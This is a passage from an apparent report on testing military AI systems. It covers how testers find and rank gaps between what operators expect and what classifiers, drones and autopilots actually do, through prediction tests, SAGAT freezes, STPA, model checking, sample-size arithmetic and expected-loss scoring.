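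But people do not always use what they know, as Sarter and Woods found with the autothrottle. Conversely, Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. A knowledge test can therefore miss an operator's gap or reveal one that doesn't matter.

### Freezing the mission

Operators who predict well in a quiet room may do worse when they are busy. Testers can use freeze probes to question them in the middle of a simulated mission. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. The simulation stops at moments operators can't predict, the displays go blank, and operators answer questions about the situation, such as where the vehicles are and what they are doing.

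In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation and ask operators about the current situation. SAGAT measures situational awareness rather than operators' mental models, but testers can add a question about what the AI system will do next. This tests operators' predictions under a realistic workload.

The two kinds of question are most useful together. If an operator describes the scene correctly but predicts the wrong label, the mental model is probably wrong. If the operator gets both wrong, testers can't tell whether the operator would have predicted correctly with an accurate picture of the scene, so they can describe the scene and ask for another prediction.

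Freezes interrupt the mission and are impossible in a live aircraft, so simulation is the obvious place for them. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing already requires test strategies to include modelling and simulation that support tests of human-machine teaming and of rare and dangerous conditions.

### Watching what operators do

Testers can also record whether operators accept, check or override the system's output. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the defence and intelligence agencies, recommends having fielded software collect these data automatically because this does not disturb the operator. The data come from real work, and there can be a lot of them.

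But testers cannot tell from reliance alone what an operator believes about the system. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on mental models, warns that workload, stress and fatigue also affect behaviour. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers, describes experiments suggesting that people in stressful situations will follow a robot they do not trust, even into danger.

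An operator who accepts the wrong label on the school bus because the unit's procedure requires it may already know that the classifier always guesses, so teaching them how it works would change nothing. Another operator may have the false belief about the classifier but override the label because they recognised the bus.

Eye tracking has a similar weakness. It can show that an operator looked at the confidence score, but Andrews and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to connect eye movements with the thinking behind them.

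### Interviews and teach-back

The methods so far all depend on testers choosing the right question or situation. If it never occurs to them that an operator might expect an "unknown" label, they may not include a clip that exposes this belief. An interview gives the operator a chance to mention it.

In a teach-back, the operator explains the system as if to a new colleague. An operator who says "it'll tell you when it isn't sure" has revealed a gap without being asked, if the system gives no such warning. Asking operators in interviews to imagine circumstances in which the system would go wrong is a good way to explore their awareness of its limits. In the ShadowBox Lite exercise, operators read an explanation of the system, list what is good and bad about it, and compare their list with an expert's.

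Hoffman and colleagues describe a way to score operators' explanations of how a system works. Researchers break an expert's explanation into separate statements and calculate the percentage that also appear in the operator's explanation. For a car's cruise control, one expert explanation contains six statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The percentage is a rough measure of how complete the operator's model is, but the statement about the magnet counts as much as the one about calculating speed. Military testers would do better to count only the statements that affect what operators predict the system will do.

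Interviews take time to analyse and depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. People also overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and may invent a reason for something they did without much thought. Interviews are therefore best for discovering beliefs that testers can then check with a prediction test. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for such interviews. That may be enough to discover common beliefs, but is far too few to show that a dangerous belief is rare.

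### Trust surveys

Surveys are the easiest of these methods to run. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 surveys of trust in automation, robots and computers, and researchers have validated some much better than others. Some measure only how much a person trusts a system. Others measure the components of trust separately, which can help to explain why the person trusts it.

For testers who want a short survey of the second kind, Razin and Alexander suggest the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a scale by Wojton and colleagues. Some of its nine statements are about whether the user understands the system, and others are about how well it performs. A busy operator can complete it after a mission. TOAST can show that operators feel they understand a system, but not that they are right. For example, one statement is that the user understands the system's limitations, and the operator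 in the school bus example could sincerely agree with it. A low score is still a good reason to find out why.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured the gap between how predictable people find a system and how well they can predict it. They showed 200 online workers 20 sentences from made-up restaurant reviews, each labelled positive or negative by a classifier. The classifier was wrong about half of them and had some quirks, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not". Participants then predicted its labels for new sentences and rated how predictable they found it.

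These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of correct predictions. When the researchers allowed for trust and several other factors, people who found the classifier more predictable predicted it slightly better. In the same analysis, people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

Participants who saw a version of the classifier with added randomness predicted it less accurately but did not rate it as less predictable. Explaining the classifier's verdicts with heatmaps instead of bar charts made people rate it as more predictable but did not help them predict it better. A new display could therefore raise survey scores in a military test without closing any gap between what operators expect and what the system does.

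Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants did not notice the randomness because they could rely on their own reading of each review. Operators looking at vehicles could easily do the same. The groups with added randomness had only 25 people each, and the participants were not soldiers, so the effect might be much larger or smaller in a military test.

Trust surveys can still be useful despite these results. Razin and Alexander report strong evidence that people who can predict a system have better calibrated trust. Calibrated trust can be low, so this finding is compatible with Schuff and colleagues' result that more trusting people predicted the system less accurately. However, one survey at the end of a test can't show whether trust is calibrated.

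The CDAO admits in its human systems integration framework that existing mental model scales suit military testing poorly. Even a better general scale could not show which situations an operator would get wrong, so a test team has to write questions about its own system.

### Linking the data to one person and one event

Since each method has blind spots, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. They cite a study in which the people who drew the best diagrams of a system were not the best at predicting what it would do. Under the CDAO's framework, testers should also link the different kinds of data to the same person and mission event.

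The link matters because identical averages can have different causes. Suppose half of the 24 operators wrongly predict that the classifier will show "unknown" for the bus, and half accept the wrong label when it appears. If these are the same 12 people, the false belief probably explains the mistake, and correcting it should help. If they are different people, those who accepted the label already knew that it might be a guess, so something else caused the mistake, perhaps workload or procedure.

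Linking data to the event also matters, because an operator may trust the classifier in daylight and doubt it at night, and a survey at the end of the day would blend the two. The test team can give each operator a code and put a shared time stamp on the survey answers, freeze probes and software logs. It has to plan this before the test, because nobody can reliably match anonymous surveys to software logs afterwards.

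### How many operators does a test need?

Even a well-designed test can miss a rare gap. In the earlier example, 24 operators each answered 20 questions. If every prediction had been correct and all 480 answers were independent, testers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrong predictions was below about 0.6%. This comes from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n independent trials with no wrong predictions.

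But the answers are not independent. An operator who understands the classifier will tend to get all 20 questions right, and one who doesn't will get several wrong, so the twentieth answer from the same person adds less than the first answer from someone new. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 480 answers are then equivalent to 480/4.8 = 100 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

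Adding operators helps more than adding questions. If 48 operators answered 10 questions each, there would still be 480 answers, but the design effect would fall to 2.8 and the upper limit to about 1.7%. However, operators are usually scarce, and a programme may struggle to borrow even 24 from their units.

The limit also depends on a correlation that the team has to assume, because a test with no wrong answers doesn't show how wrong answers cluster. With a correlation of 0.5, the same 480 answers would count as only about 46 independent ones, and the limit would be over 6%. The team should take the correlation from earlier tests of similar systems and report the limit for several values.

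The 3% also covers both kinds of wrong prediction. To estimate an upper limit for the dangerous kind, where an operator expects success and the system fails, testers can count only the answers about situations in which the system fails. Four such situations give 96 answers, equivalent to 60 independent ones, and the limit is about 5%.

The biggest weakness is that all 24 operators answered questions about the same 20 situations. The calculation doesn't cover situations the team left out. Even if the team had picked the 20 at random from all the situations the system will encounter, and no operator had answered wrongly, the result would be consistent with operators going wrong in up to 14% of situations. Teams seldom pick situations at random, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed.

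The limit also does not apply to operators with different training or to a later version of the software. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers lists rapid changes in configuration as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. A 3% chance of a wrong prediction can still be too high, because operators who make 1,000 predictions in a campaign could be wrong about 30 times.

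### Golden crews and undertrained crews

All these calculations assume that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the system. Under federal law, the purpose of operational testing is to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". But programmes have reasons to choose a "golden crew" with unusual skill or experience, such as operators who have worked alongside the developers for months.

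A golden crew, which has had months of practice with the system, may have seen the classifier mislabel dozens of buses and learned what to expect. Its members will do well in a prediction test, and the test team will conclude that there is no gap between what operators expect and what the system does. But the next unit to receive the system will not have had that practice. Golden crews are still useful for finding out how accurate operators' predictions can become. If they can't predict the system's behaviour, training is unlikely to help other operators do so.

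Undertrained crews cause the opposite problem, as the army found with a Patriot missile unit. They reveal gaps that the planned training would have closed, so the programme may pay for an unnecessary design change. Or it may blame every bad result on lack of training and overlook a real design fault.

The best test crew has completed the same course that units will get, with the same handbook and about the same amount of practice. The course therefore has to exist before the test, and often it doesn't. A team that can't wait for it should record each operator's training and experience and report results separately for novices and experts. If experts predict the system's behaviour well and novices don't, experience seems to close the gap, although the experts may have been more able to start with.

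The setting has to be realistic too. ARLIS recommends matching the context of the test to the context of use, including how teams work together. An operator may predict the classifier's behaviour well when working alone but badly when a commander is asking for an answer over the radio.

### Does asking change the answer?

Andrews and colleagues warn that questions can shape a person's mental model by drawing attention to things they had not considered. Asking how trustworthy an AI is, for instance, may make the operator more sceptical. An operator who has just had to say what the classifier does with an unfamiliar object may look more carefully at the next label. Hoffman and colleagues report that explaining a system in one's own words improves understanding of it, so using a teach-back to measure an operator's understanding also improves it.

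Operators who answer prediction questions throughout a mission may behave more cautiously than they would in the field, so the test would understate how often they rely on wrong labels. The test could instead overstate this reliance if operators feel committed to a prediction they have just made out loud.

Testers can check whether asking questions during a mission changes operators' behaviour by splitting the operators at random. One group answers questions during the mission, and the other carries out the same mission without interruption and takes the prediction test afterwards. If the first group overrides many more labels, the questions probably changed its behaviour. With 24 operators, each group would have only 12, so the comparison would detect only a large effect. A smaller programme can run the uninterrupted mission first, which gives less detail about what operators expected at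 each moment but keeps the questions from affecting the record of how much they relied on the system.

Asking operators to predict what the system will do may itself reduce their mistakes. If it does, trainers could build the question into their exercises.

### What recent military tests have measured

Few published military tests measure operators' predictions. Most evidence on how to run and score these tests comes from studies of students and online workers. Military experiments with AI tend to report how well or how fast the person and the system performed together. For example, the Air Force's public accounts of its 2025 DASH experiments focus on how quickly battle managers working with AI tools produced plans and how good those plans were.

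In slides published by SERC (2025), a systems engineering research centre funded by the Defense Department, Singh and Szajnfarber describe a simulation of human-AI teams clearing bombs. They scored the teams on the number of bombs hit and the number of objects misclassified. Both the environment and the way the team combined human and AI significantly affected the scores. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of bombs greatly changed how some team arrangements compared with others.

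That is a good reason to test people and AI together and in more than one setting. But testers can't tell from the number of bombs hit whether a person expected the AI to miss them. A team that hits a bomb because the operator trusted a wrong label needs a different remedy from one that hits it because the operator was too busy to respond. The Pentagon has funded work on better measures, including the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023. Adding a few prediction questions to an experiment like DASH would take little extra work, since the operators, the system and the scenarios are already there.

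## How can testers find the situations where expectation and behaviour part?

A prediction test can reveal gaps only in the situations it includes, and testers can score a prediction only if they know what the system does in that situation. Choosing the right situations and knowing the system's behaviour in them are both difficult, because a fielded system meets far more conditions than anyone can test. If a classifier's accuracy depends on ten factors, such as light, weather, range and camera angle, and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. At one minute each, a team working around the clock would need about two years to test them all.

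To find where operators' expectations differ from the system's behaviour, test teams can reason backwards from dangerous actions, compare computer models of the machine and the operator, search for the conditions in which the system starts to fail, or let operators use it freely and watch what they do. The first two methods can start before the system exists, but the last two need a working version or a good simulation.

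### Working backwards from a dangerous action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Older methods focus mostly on parts that can break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, as in the school bus example.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends the method and sets out its four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls what, identify the control actions that could cause harm, and work out how each could happen. Harm can come from taking an action, failing to take it, taking it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long.

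Each controller in the diagram, whether a person or software, has a "process model" of what it controls. A person's process model is their mental model, so analysts can trace a harmful action back to a wrong belief. The original method gave little guidance on why people act as they do. In an MIT master's thesis, France (2017) added guidance to help analysts understand why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied this extension to pilots recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the crash of Air France flight 447.

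Engineers from General Motors and MIT used it on cars that park themselves. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, start from one harmful omission: the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Analysts list what the driver needs to know to act safely. Here it is whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether there is an obstacle in the car's path.
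2. They work out how each belief could be wrong. The driver may think the system is on when it is off, may expect it to brake when it won't, or may see an obstacle without realising that the car will hit it.
3. They look for ways the driver could have come to the wrong belief. The system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change and not understood it.
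4. They look for reasons why a driver who is right about all these things might still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react.

Step 4 is easy to leave out, but a driver can be right about the car and wrong about what they themselves can do.

Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows they don't know whether there is one. The second driver may stop and check. The operator in the school bus example was like the first driver and had no reason to check a label that looked like an identification.

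For that classifier, the harmful action is authorising fires on a vehicle that is not a target. The operator could be wrong about what a label means, whether the video is live, or what is on the road. Testers can try each possibility in turn, using a vehicle that fits none of the labels, a frozen feed, and a bus half hidden by a wall. A prediction test can then show whether real operators hold the beliefs the analysts imagined.

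Green and colleagues compared four designs, ranging from one that only steers to one that also brakes, changes gear and watches for obstacles. They found 47 possible unsafe actions for the simplest design and 72 for the most automated. The computer's unsafe actions rose from 5 to 28, while the driver's barely changed, from 42 to 44. This suggests that automating more of a task leaves the person with about as many ways to make a mistake. The counts don't account for how likely each action is, so they don't show that the simplest design is safest.

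Some evidence suggests that the method finds problems other reviews miss. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that used it on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the human and the software had been ambiguous, and mental model gaps are likely there.

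*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a broader trial, sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, in which about 20 experts from aviation agencies applied STPA to real aircraft systems. The experts found flaws that independent teams using standard methods had missed. The organisers compared the results with safety events from the systems' use, which neither group had known about.

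This is encouraging, but most of the report's conclusions come from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The participants also had help that a test team may lack. Thomas and Van Houdt say a project needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, quality varies widely with the skill of the people involved. The analysts, like the writers of a prediction test, may fail to think of a belief that operators hold.

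### Checking each message between person and machine

STPA starts from harm, but analysts can also start from each point where information passes between the person and the AI, and work out how that exchange could go wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a five-step method for this.

Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark every arrow that crosses between the loops. They apply a general list of failures to each arrow, adapt the list to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

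The general list looks at the exchange in two ways. One concerns the person's intent: whether they use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the machine's output, and includes these questions:

- How often is the output acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
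- How does the system report its confidence?
- Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, or all at once?

These questions suit learned systems better than a list of broken parts would. Most of them also point to something an operator could mispredict. For example, an operator may expect two nearly identical pictures to get the same label, and testers would try such pairs to answer the third question.

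Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure they list is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. They trace this failure forward and find that the controller may either start ignoring the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them. They also trace it back and find that unusual data or small changes in the input could cause it. The worked example covers only a few of the exchanges in one activity, and nobody has yet shown that teams using this method find more gaps than teams using STPA or an experienced engineer's judgement.

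### Comparing the machine with the operator's belief

Analysts who know exactly how a system changes modes can have a computer find mismatches between the operator's expectations and the system's behaviour. They describe both the system and the operator's beliefs about it as state machines. A state machine lists the states something can be in and the rules for how events move it from one state to another.

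Consider a drone that follows a vehicle chosen by the operator, vehicle A. If it loses sight of A, it searches, and follows the first vehicle it sees. The operator believes that it waits for A to come back. The drone has three states (following A, searching, following B) and the operator's model has two (following A, waiting for A). Here is one possible sequence of events:

| Event | What the drone does | What the operator believes |
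|---|---|---|
| Operator selects A | Follows A | It is following A |
| A goes under a bridge | Searches | It is waiting for A |
| B comes into view | Follows B | It is waiting for A |
| A comes out from the bridge | Keeps following B | It is following A |

The two descriptions first differ at the third event, but a tester who stopped there would miss a more dangerous moment. By the fourth event, the operator thinks everything is back to normal, and an order to strike the vehicle the drone is following would hit B.

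Three drone states and two beliefs make six possible pairs. Trying every event in every order from the first row shows that only the four pairs in the table can occur, and two of them are mismatches. This example is small enough to check by hand, but checking real systems requires a computer.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used model checking to find where an airliner's autopilot could behave differently from what the pilot expected. In model checking, a program tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that break a stated rule. Rushby's rule was that the autopilot must behave as the pilot believes it will.

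In a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions, one captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that height, the autopilot switched itself into a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, now without a limit. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened. The main clue had been a label disappearing from a display.

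Rushby gave the imaginary pilot the simple belief that once the limit is on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot cancels it. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had suggested, which kept the limit armed until the aircraft reached it. The program found a new mismatch, because pressing the button to hold the current altitude now cancelled the limit, which the pilot would not expect. Rushby corrected that and found another mismatch, in which the aircraft would continue levelling off even after the pilot cancelled the limit. The program reported no mismatches only after a further change. A design fix can therefore create new gaps, and a model like this lets engineers look for them in minutes.

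The same technique can test a display. Rushby added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the limit is on, and the program found many mismatches. He then added a light showing the true setting, which the pilot checked before every action. Some mismatches remained, but they no longer led the pilot to mispredict the result of an action. Rushby also cites work by Degani and Heymann on an autopilot whose pilots could not accurately predict the results of some actions. This can happen when the autopilot responds differently to the same button in two states that look the same on the display. Pilots can't tell such states apart by watching the screen more closely, although training might teach them to remember the steps that led to the current state.

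Analysts can't read mental models directly, so they have to guess what operators believe. Rushby suggests starting from the training material, or writing the instruction manual as a state machine and checking it against the system. Analysts could also compare the mental model that suits one aircraft with a different aircraft, to see what pilots switching between them need to learn. A service replacing one drone with another could do the same.

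A clean result covers only the descriptions given to the computer, and Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) explain in their review of such methods, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, that the proof concerns a suitably scaled model of the system. Rushby's approach also leaves out operators who know the right answer but are too busy to recall it. Simulation can cover some of what these models omit. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined simulation with model checking to look for automation surprises early in design.

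### Why learned systems resist the method

Rushby could ignore the aircraft's exact altitude because all that mattered was whether it was near the chosen height. Engineers knew this because they had written the rule. A neural network's rule for telling a bus from a missile launcher comes from training instead and is spread over millions of numbers, so engineers can't easily tell which differences between pictures they could safely ignore.

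Testers cannot try every picture, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. For some networks, mathematical proofs can cover small changes to a particular picture, but testers cannot use them to find which pictures the operator will misjudge.

The method still works on the ordinary software around the network. Analysts can treat the classifier as a box that may output any of its labels at any time, and check what the display and the weapon controls do next. They can even find the school bus gap this way. When an object fits none of the labels, the operator's model moves to "unknown" while the machine moves to one of its labels, so the two differ after a single event. But the check will find this gap only if somebody has written the operator's belief into the model, and it can't predict which label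 a real bus will get.

### Searching for the edge of good performance

For a learned component, testers mostly have to run the system and see where it fails. They can't run all of the million combinations from the start of this section, but they can use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of values from two different conditions at least once. Ten conditions with four values each give 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so a team needs at least 16 tests, and software can usually find a set of a few dozen that covers every pair.

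Testing every pair of values finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, such as fog or a low sun behind a vehicle. It can miss a failure that needs three, such as a bus at dusk with its stop sign out. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 tests, and in practice more. A learned system can also get one picture right and fail on another taken in the same listed conditions, so each combination needs several different pictures.

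Simulation can supply that variety. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends domain randomisation, in which software automatically varies conditions such as lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise. It also recommends tools that find the conditions where the system's output changes rapidly and concentrate the tests there.

Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 94% of vehicles at 1,000 metres and 50% at 1,500. Testers try 1,250 metres and find 91%, so most of the drop occurs between 1,250 and 1,500 metres. They can keep halving the interval until they have located the drop precisely enough.

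Testers then show operators clips from both sides of the system's limit, for example one set at 1,200 metres and another at 1,500, and ask whether the label will be right. An operator who gives the same answer at both distances does not know where the limit is. If all the clips were at 500 metres, an operator who always expects success would seem as well informed as one who knows the exact limit.

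Testers also need to know where operators expect the system to fail, because the gaps lie where those expectations differ from the system's actual limits. If operators distrust the classifier in light rain, where it works well, testers who look only for its failures will miss that gap. Testers can ask operators beforehand which conditions would worry them and add those conditions to the test.

The guidebook warns that these searches need simulations that are representative enough, and that testers can skew the results by choosing the wrong ranges to vary. Finding an edge in a simulator is a good reason to run a live test at that point, but it doesn't replace the live test. Some failures have no edge to map. If a classifier fails once in 1,000 pictures for no visible reason, operators can learn only that it occasionally fails.

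### The mission can move the edge

Testers who chart a classifier's behaviour have reason to vary the mission as well as the images, because team rankings changed on a larger map in Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation.

In Singh and Szajnfarber's set-up, a drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI decides whether it is clear of mines, and one of them chooses the route for a ground vehicle. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with terrain. In one arrangement, the human and the AI each classify the terrain that suits them. In another, the AI overrides the human when it disagrees and is clearly more confident.

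Some mixed teams performed outside the range between a human alone and an AI alone, contrary to what one might expect. The larger map left the confidence of the human and the AI unchanged, so a tester who checked only the classifier would have seen no reason to repeat the test.

The study also simulated its human operators. In one arrangement, the simulated human approves the AI's classifications using a confidence threshold that falls after each correct decision and rises by 20% after an encounter with a mine. Real operators may react differently, so the study can't show how large these effects would be in the field, but it gives testers an inexpensive way to find out which changes in the mission deserve a test with real people. A commander who has seen a team do well on a short route could easily expect the same on a long one.

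### Letting operators invent their own uses

All these methods begin with uses that somebody has thought of, but operators will think of others. The CDAO's human systems integration framework gives the example of operators using a threat-detection system to find targets.

Using the detector's warnings as a list of targets makes a false alarm much more serious. Suppose a convoy passes 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are threats, and the detector flags 90% of the threats and 10% of the harmless vehicles. It raises 116 alarms, 18 of them real. This may be acceptable for warnings, because a driver who slows down for a harmless truck loses only a minute. If the same alarms were used as a target list, 84% of the vehicles on it would be harmless. The detector behaves as it did before, and an operator who has come to respect its warnings may not realise how few of them are true.

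Testers can look for such uses in free play, in which operators have a mission and the system but no script. Free play has to last long enough for operators to go beyond their training and start taking shortcuts. Suppose each operator has a 2% chance per week of inventing a particular use. With 12 operators, a one-week exercise has about a 22% chance of revealing it, and a four-week exercise about 62%. An afternoon demonstration would almost certainly miss it.

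An observer should note what operators use the output for, as well as whether they accept it. Afterwards, testers can ask operators what uses they found for the system that nobody had taught them. Each new use needs its own prediction test and its own search for the situations where the system stops behaving as operators expect, because accuracy that is good enough for issuing a warning may be far too low for selecting a target.

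The people who plan how units will use the system need to hear about these uses early. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers says tests of human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour should inform both the system's designers and those who develop the concept of employment. They may decide to support a new use or forbid it.

Free play is a poor way to find rare failures, because operators may spend a month in good weather and testers can't repeat an event that nobody planned. It can also show that operators misuse a detector without showing the danger, if the detector happens to be right throughout the exercise. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for defence testers, recommends regular joint exercises to look for unexpected behaviour when people and autonomous systems work together. It also recommends running these live tests alongside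 simulations, since each can check the other.

### What testers need to see inside the system

When a system does something its operators didn't expect, video of the mission may not show why. A drone that turns away from its assigned vehicle may have lost sight of it, received an old order, or mistaken another vehicle for it. Testers who can't tell which of these happened don't know which other situations would produce the same surprise.

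The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", tools built into the system that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps leading to its decision. For the school bus classifier, even a log of the scores behind each label would help. It would show that the label chosen for the bus scored only 0.36, and testers could search other footage for labels chosen with similarly low scores. Testers also need a record of what was on the operator's screen at the same moment, because the system may have had information that the operator never saw.

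Testers' access to a system depends partly on contracts. Porter and colleagues argue that testers need rights to a system's decision software and the data it generates, and report that proprietary concerns have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. Without some understanding of how a system decides, testers can infer little about how it will behave at dusk from tests at noon and midnight. Porter and colleagues also want systems to have built-in recording that keeps working in exercises and real missions, so that testers can learn from situations they never thought to stage.

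Even with every parameter of a neural network, testers don't have a readable set of rules, so they still have to run it to find out what it does with a half-hidden bus. With a commercial language model that the military reaches over a network, they may not have the parameters either, and the supplier could change the model between tests. A programme can at least require the supplier to keep the tested version available, report any change, and let testers run the same question many times. It can get these terms much more easily before it signs the contract.

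## When is a gap critical to performance or safety?

A test team that searches well will find more gaps than its programme can fix. The CDAO's framework requires action only on the critical ones, but does not define "critical". A workable definition is that a gap is critical if a credible chain of events leads from the operator's wrong expectation to a loss the programme has declared unacceptable. The chain is credible if, for each step, testers have either seen it happen or have no good reason to rule it out.

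The programme should list its unacceptable losses before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to leave out whatever the test has just revealed. For safety, it can start from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the military's system safety standard. It sorts accidents, or "mishaps", into four categories of severity, using harm to people, financial loss and environmental damage:

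| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

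Under the standard, anything that could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is safety-critical, regardless of probability. A gap that could kill someone is therefore safety-critical, and its likelihood affects only how urgent it is.

Performance has no such table. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in realistic, contested conditions. A programme can turn this definition into a threshold, such as stopping 90% of incoming drones. A gap is performance-critical if it could push the unit below that threshold.

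### Five factors

Testers can estimate the harm a gap does in a year by multiplying five factors:

expected loss = N × w × a × u × L

N is the number of times the situation arises, and w is the share of those times in which the operator holds the wrong expectation. When the operator holds it, a is the share of cases in which they act on it, which includes wrongly doing nothing. When they act on it, u is the share of cases in which nobody corrects the error in time. L is the loss from each error that isn't corrected in time.

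Test results can't supply N, because testers deliberately choose situations in which the system fails. Logs from exercises and past deployments can supply it for ordinary conditions. For a future war, in which an enemy would be looking for gaps to exploit, N is a matter of judgement.

The prediction test gives w for each situation. If no operator answered wrongly, testers should use the upper confidence limit instead of zero.

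To estimate a, testers need simulated missions in which they can link each operator's prediction to that operator's next action. Some operators would act the same way without the false belief. If 80% of operators who hold the belief accept a wrong label, and 30% of those who don't hold it also accept one, the belief probably accounts for only 50 of the 80 percentage points, so a is about 0.5.

To estimate u, testers can stage the error in a simulator and count how often the operator, a colleague or a commander stops it in time. This also provides evidence for item (f) of the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, which covers recognising and reacting to unexpected behaviour. People are probably more alert in a test than usual, so the real value of u may be higher than the estimate.

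L is mostly a matter of judgement. Engineers can estimate the damage from a missile, but commanders have to decide how to weigh lives against equipment.

Multiplying the factors' averages can badly understate the risk, because the factors often rise together. Suppose w, a and u are each 10% on quiet missions and 50% on busy ones, and half of all missions are busy. Each factor averages 30%, and multiplying those averages gives 2.7%. But the true figure is 0.1% on quiet missions and 12.5% on busy ones, which averages 6.3%. Testers should multiply the factors separately for each condition and then average the results.

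### Wasted missiles and a friendly aircraft

The figures in this example are invented. Air-defence crews protect a base from drones with the help of an AI adviser, which labels each aircraft and recommends a weapon. At night, the crews wrongly expect its gun recommendations to be poor, so they ignore them and fire an interceptor missile when the gun would have worked.

They also expect the adviser to withhold its label when an aircraft sends no identification signal. It instead gives its best guess, so it could label a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile. Commanders judge that losing the aircraft and its crew would be 300 times as bad as wasting an interceptor.

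| | Ignored gun advice | Friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Situations a year (N) | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong expectation (w) | 50% | 20% |
| Crew acts on it (a) | 60% | 25% |
| Nobody corrects it in time (u) | 90% | 20% |
| Harmful events a year | 54 | 0.1 |
| Loss per event, in interceptors (L) | 1 | 300 |
| Expected loss a year | 54 | 30 |

The ignored advice has the higher expected loss, but the friendly-fire gap has the more severe worst case. The ranking by expected loss depends heavily on how much the commanders value the aircraft and crew. If they valued them at more than 540 interceptors, the friendly-fire gap would rank first on both measures.

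### Which ranking should govern?

Expected loss is a good guide to where limited time and money will prevent the most harm. It also includes frequent, undramatic losses that worst-case thinking leaves out. Those losses can lead to deaths too, because a base that wastes 54 interceptors may have none left for the next raid.

Ranking gaps by expected loss implies that saving enough equipment could make up for a death, which few commanders would accept. Expected loss is also least reliable for rare events, where a small error in one factor can change the ranking.

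Ranking gaps only by their worst case would put nearly all of them at the top, because almost any gap in a weapon system could conceivably end in someone's death. The requirement for a credible chain of events helps to prevent this.

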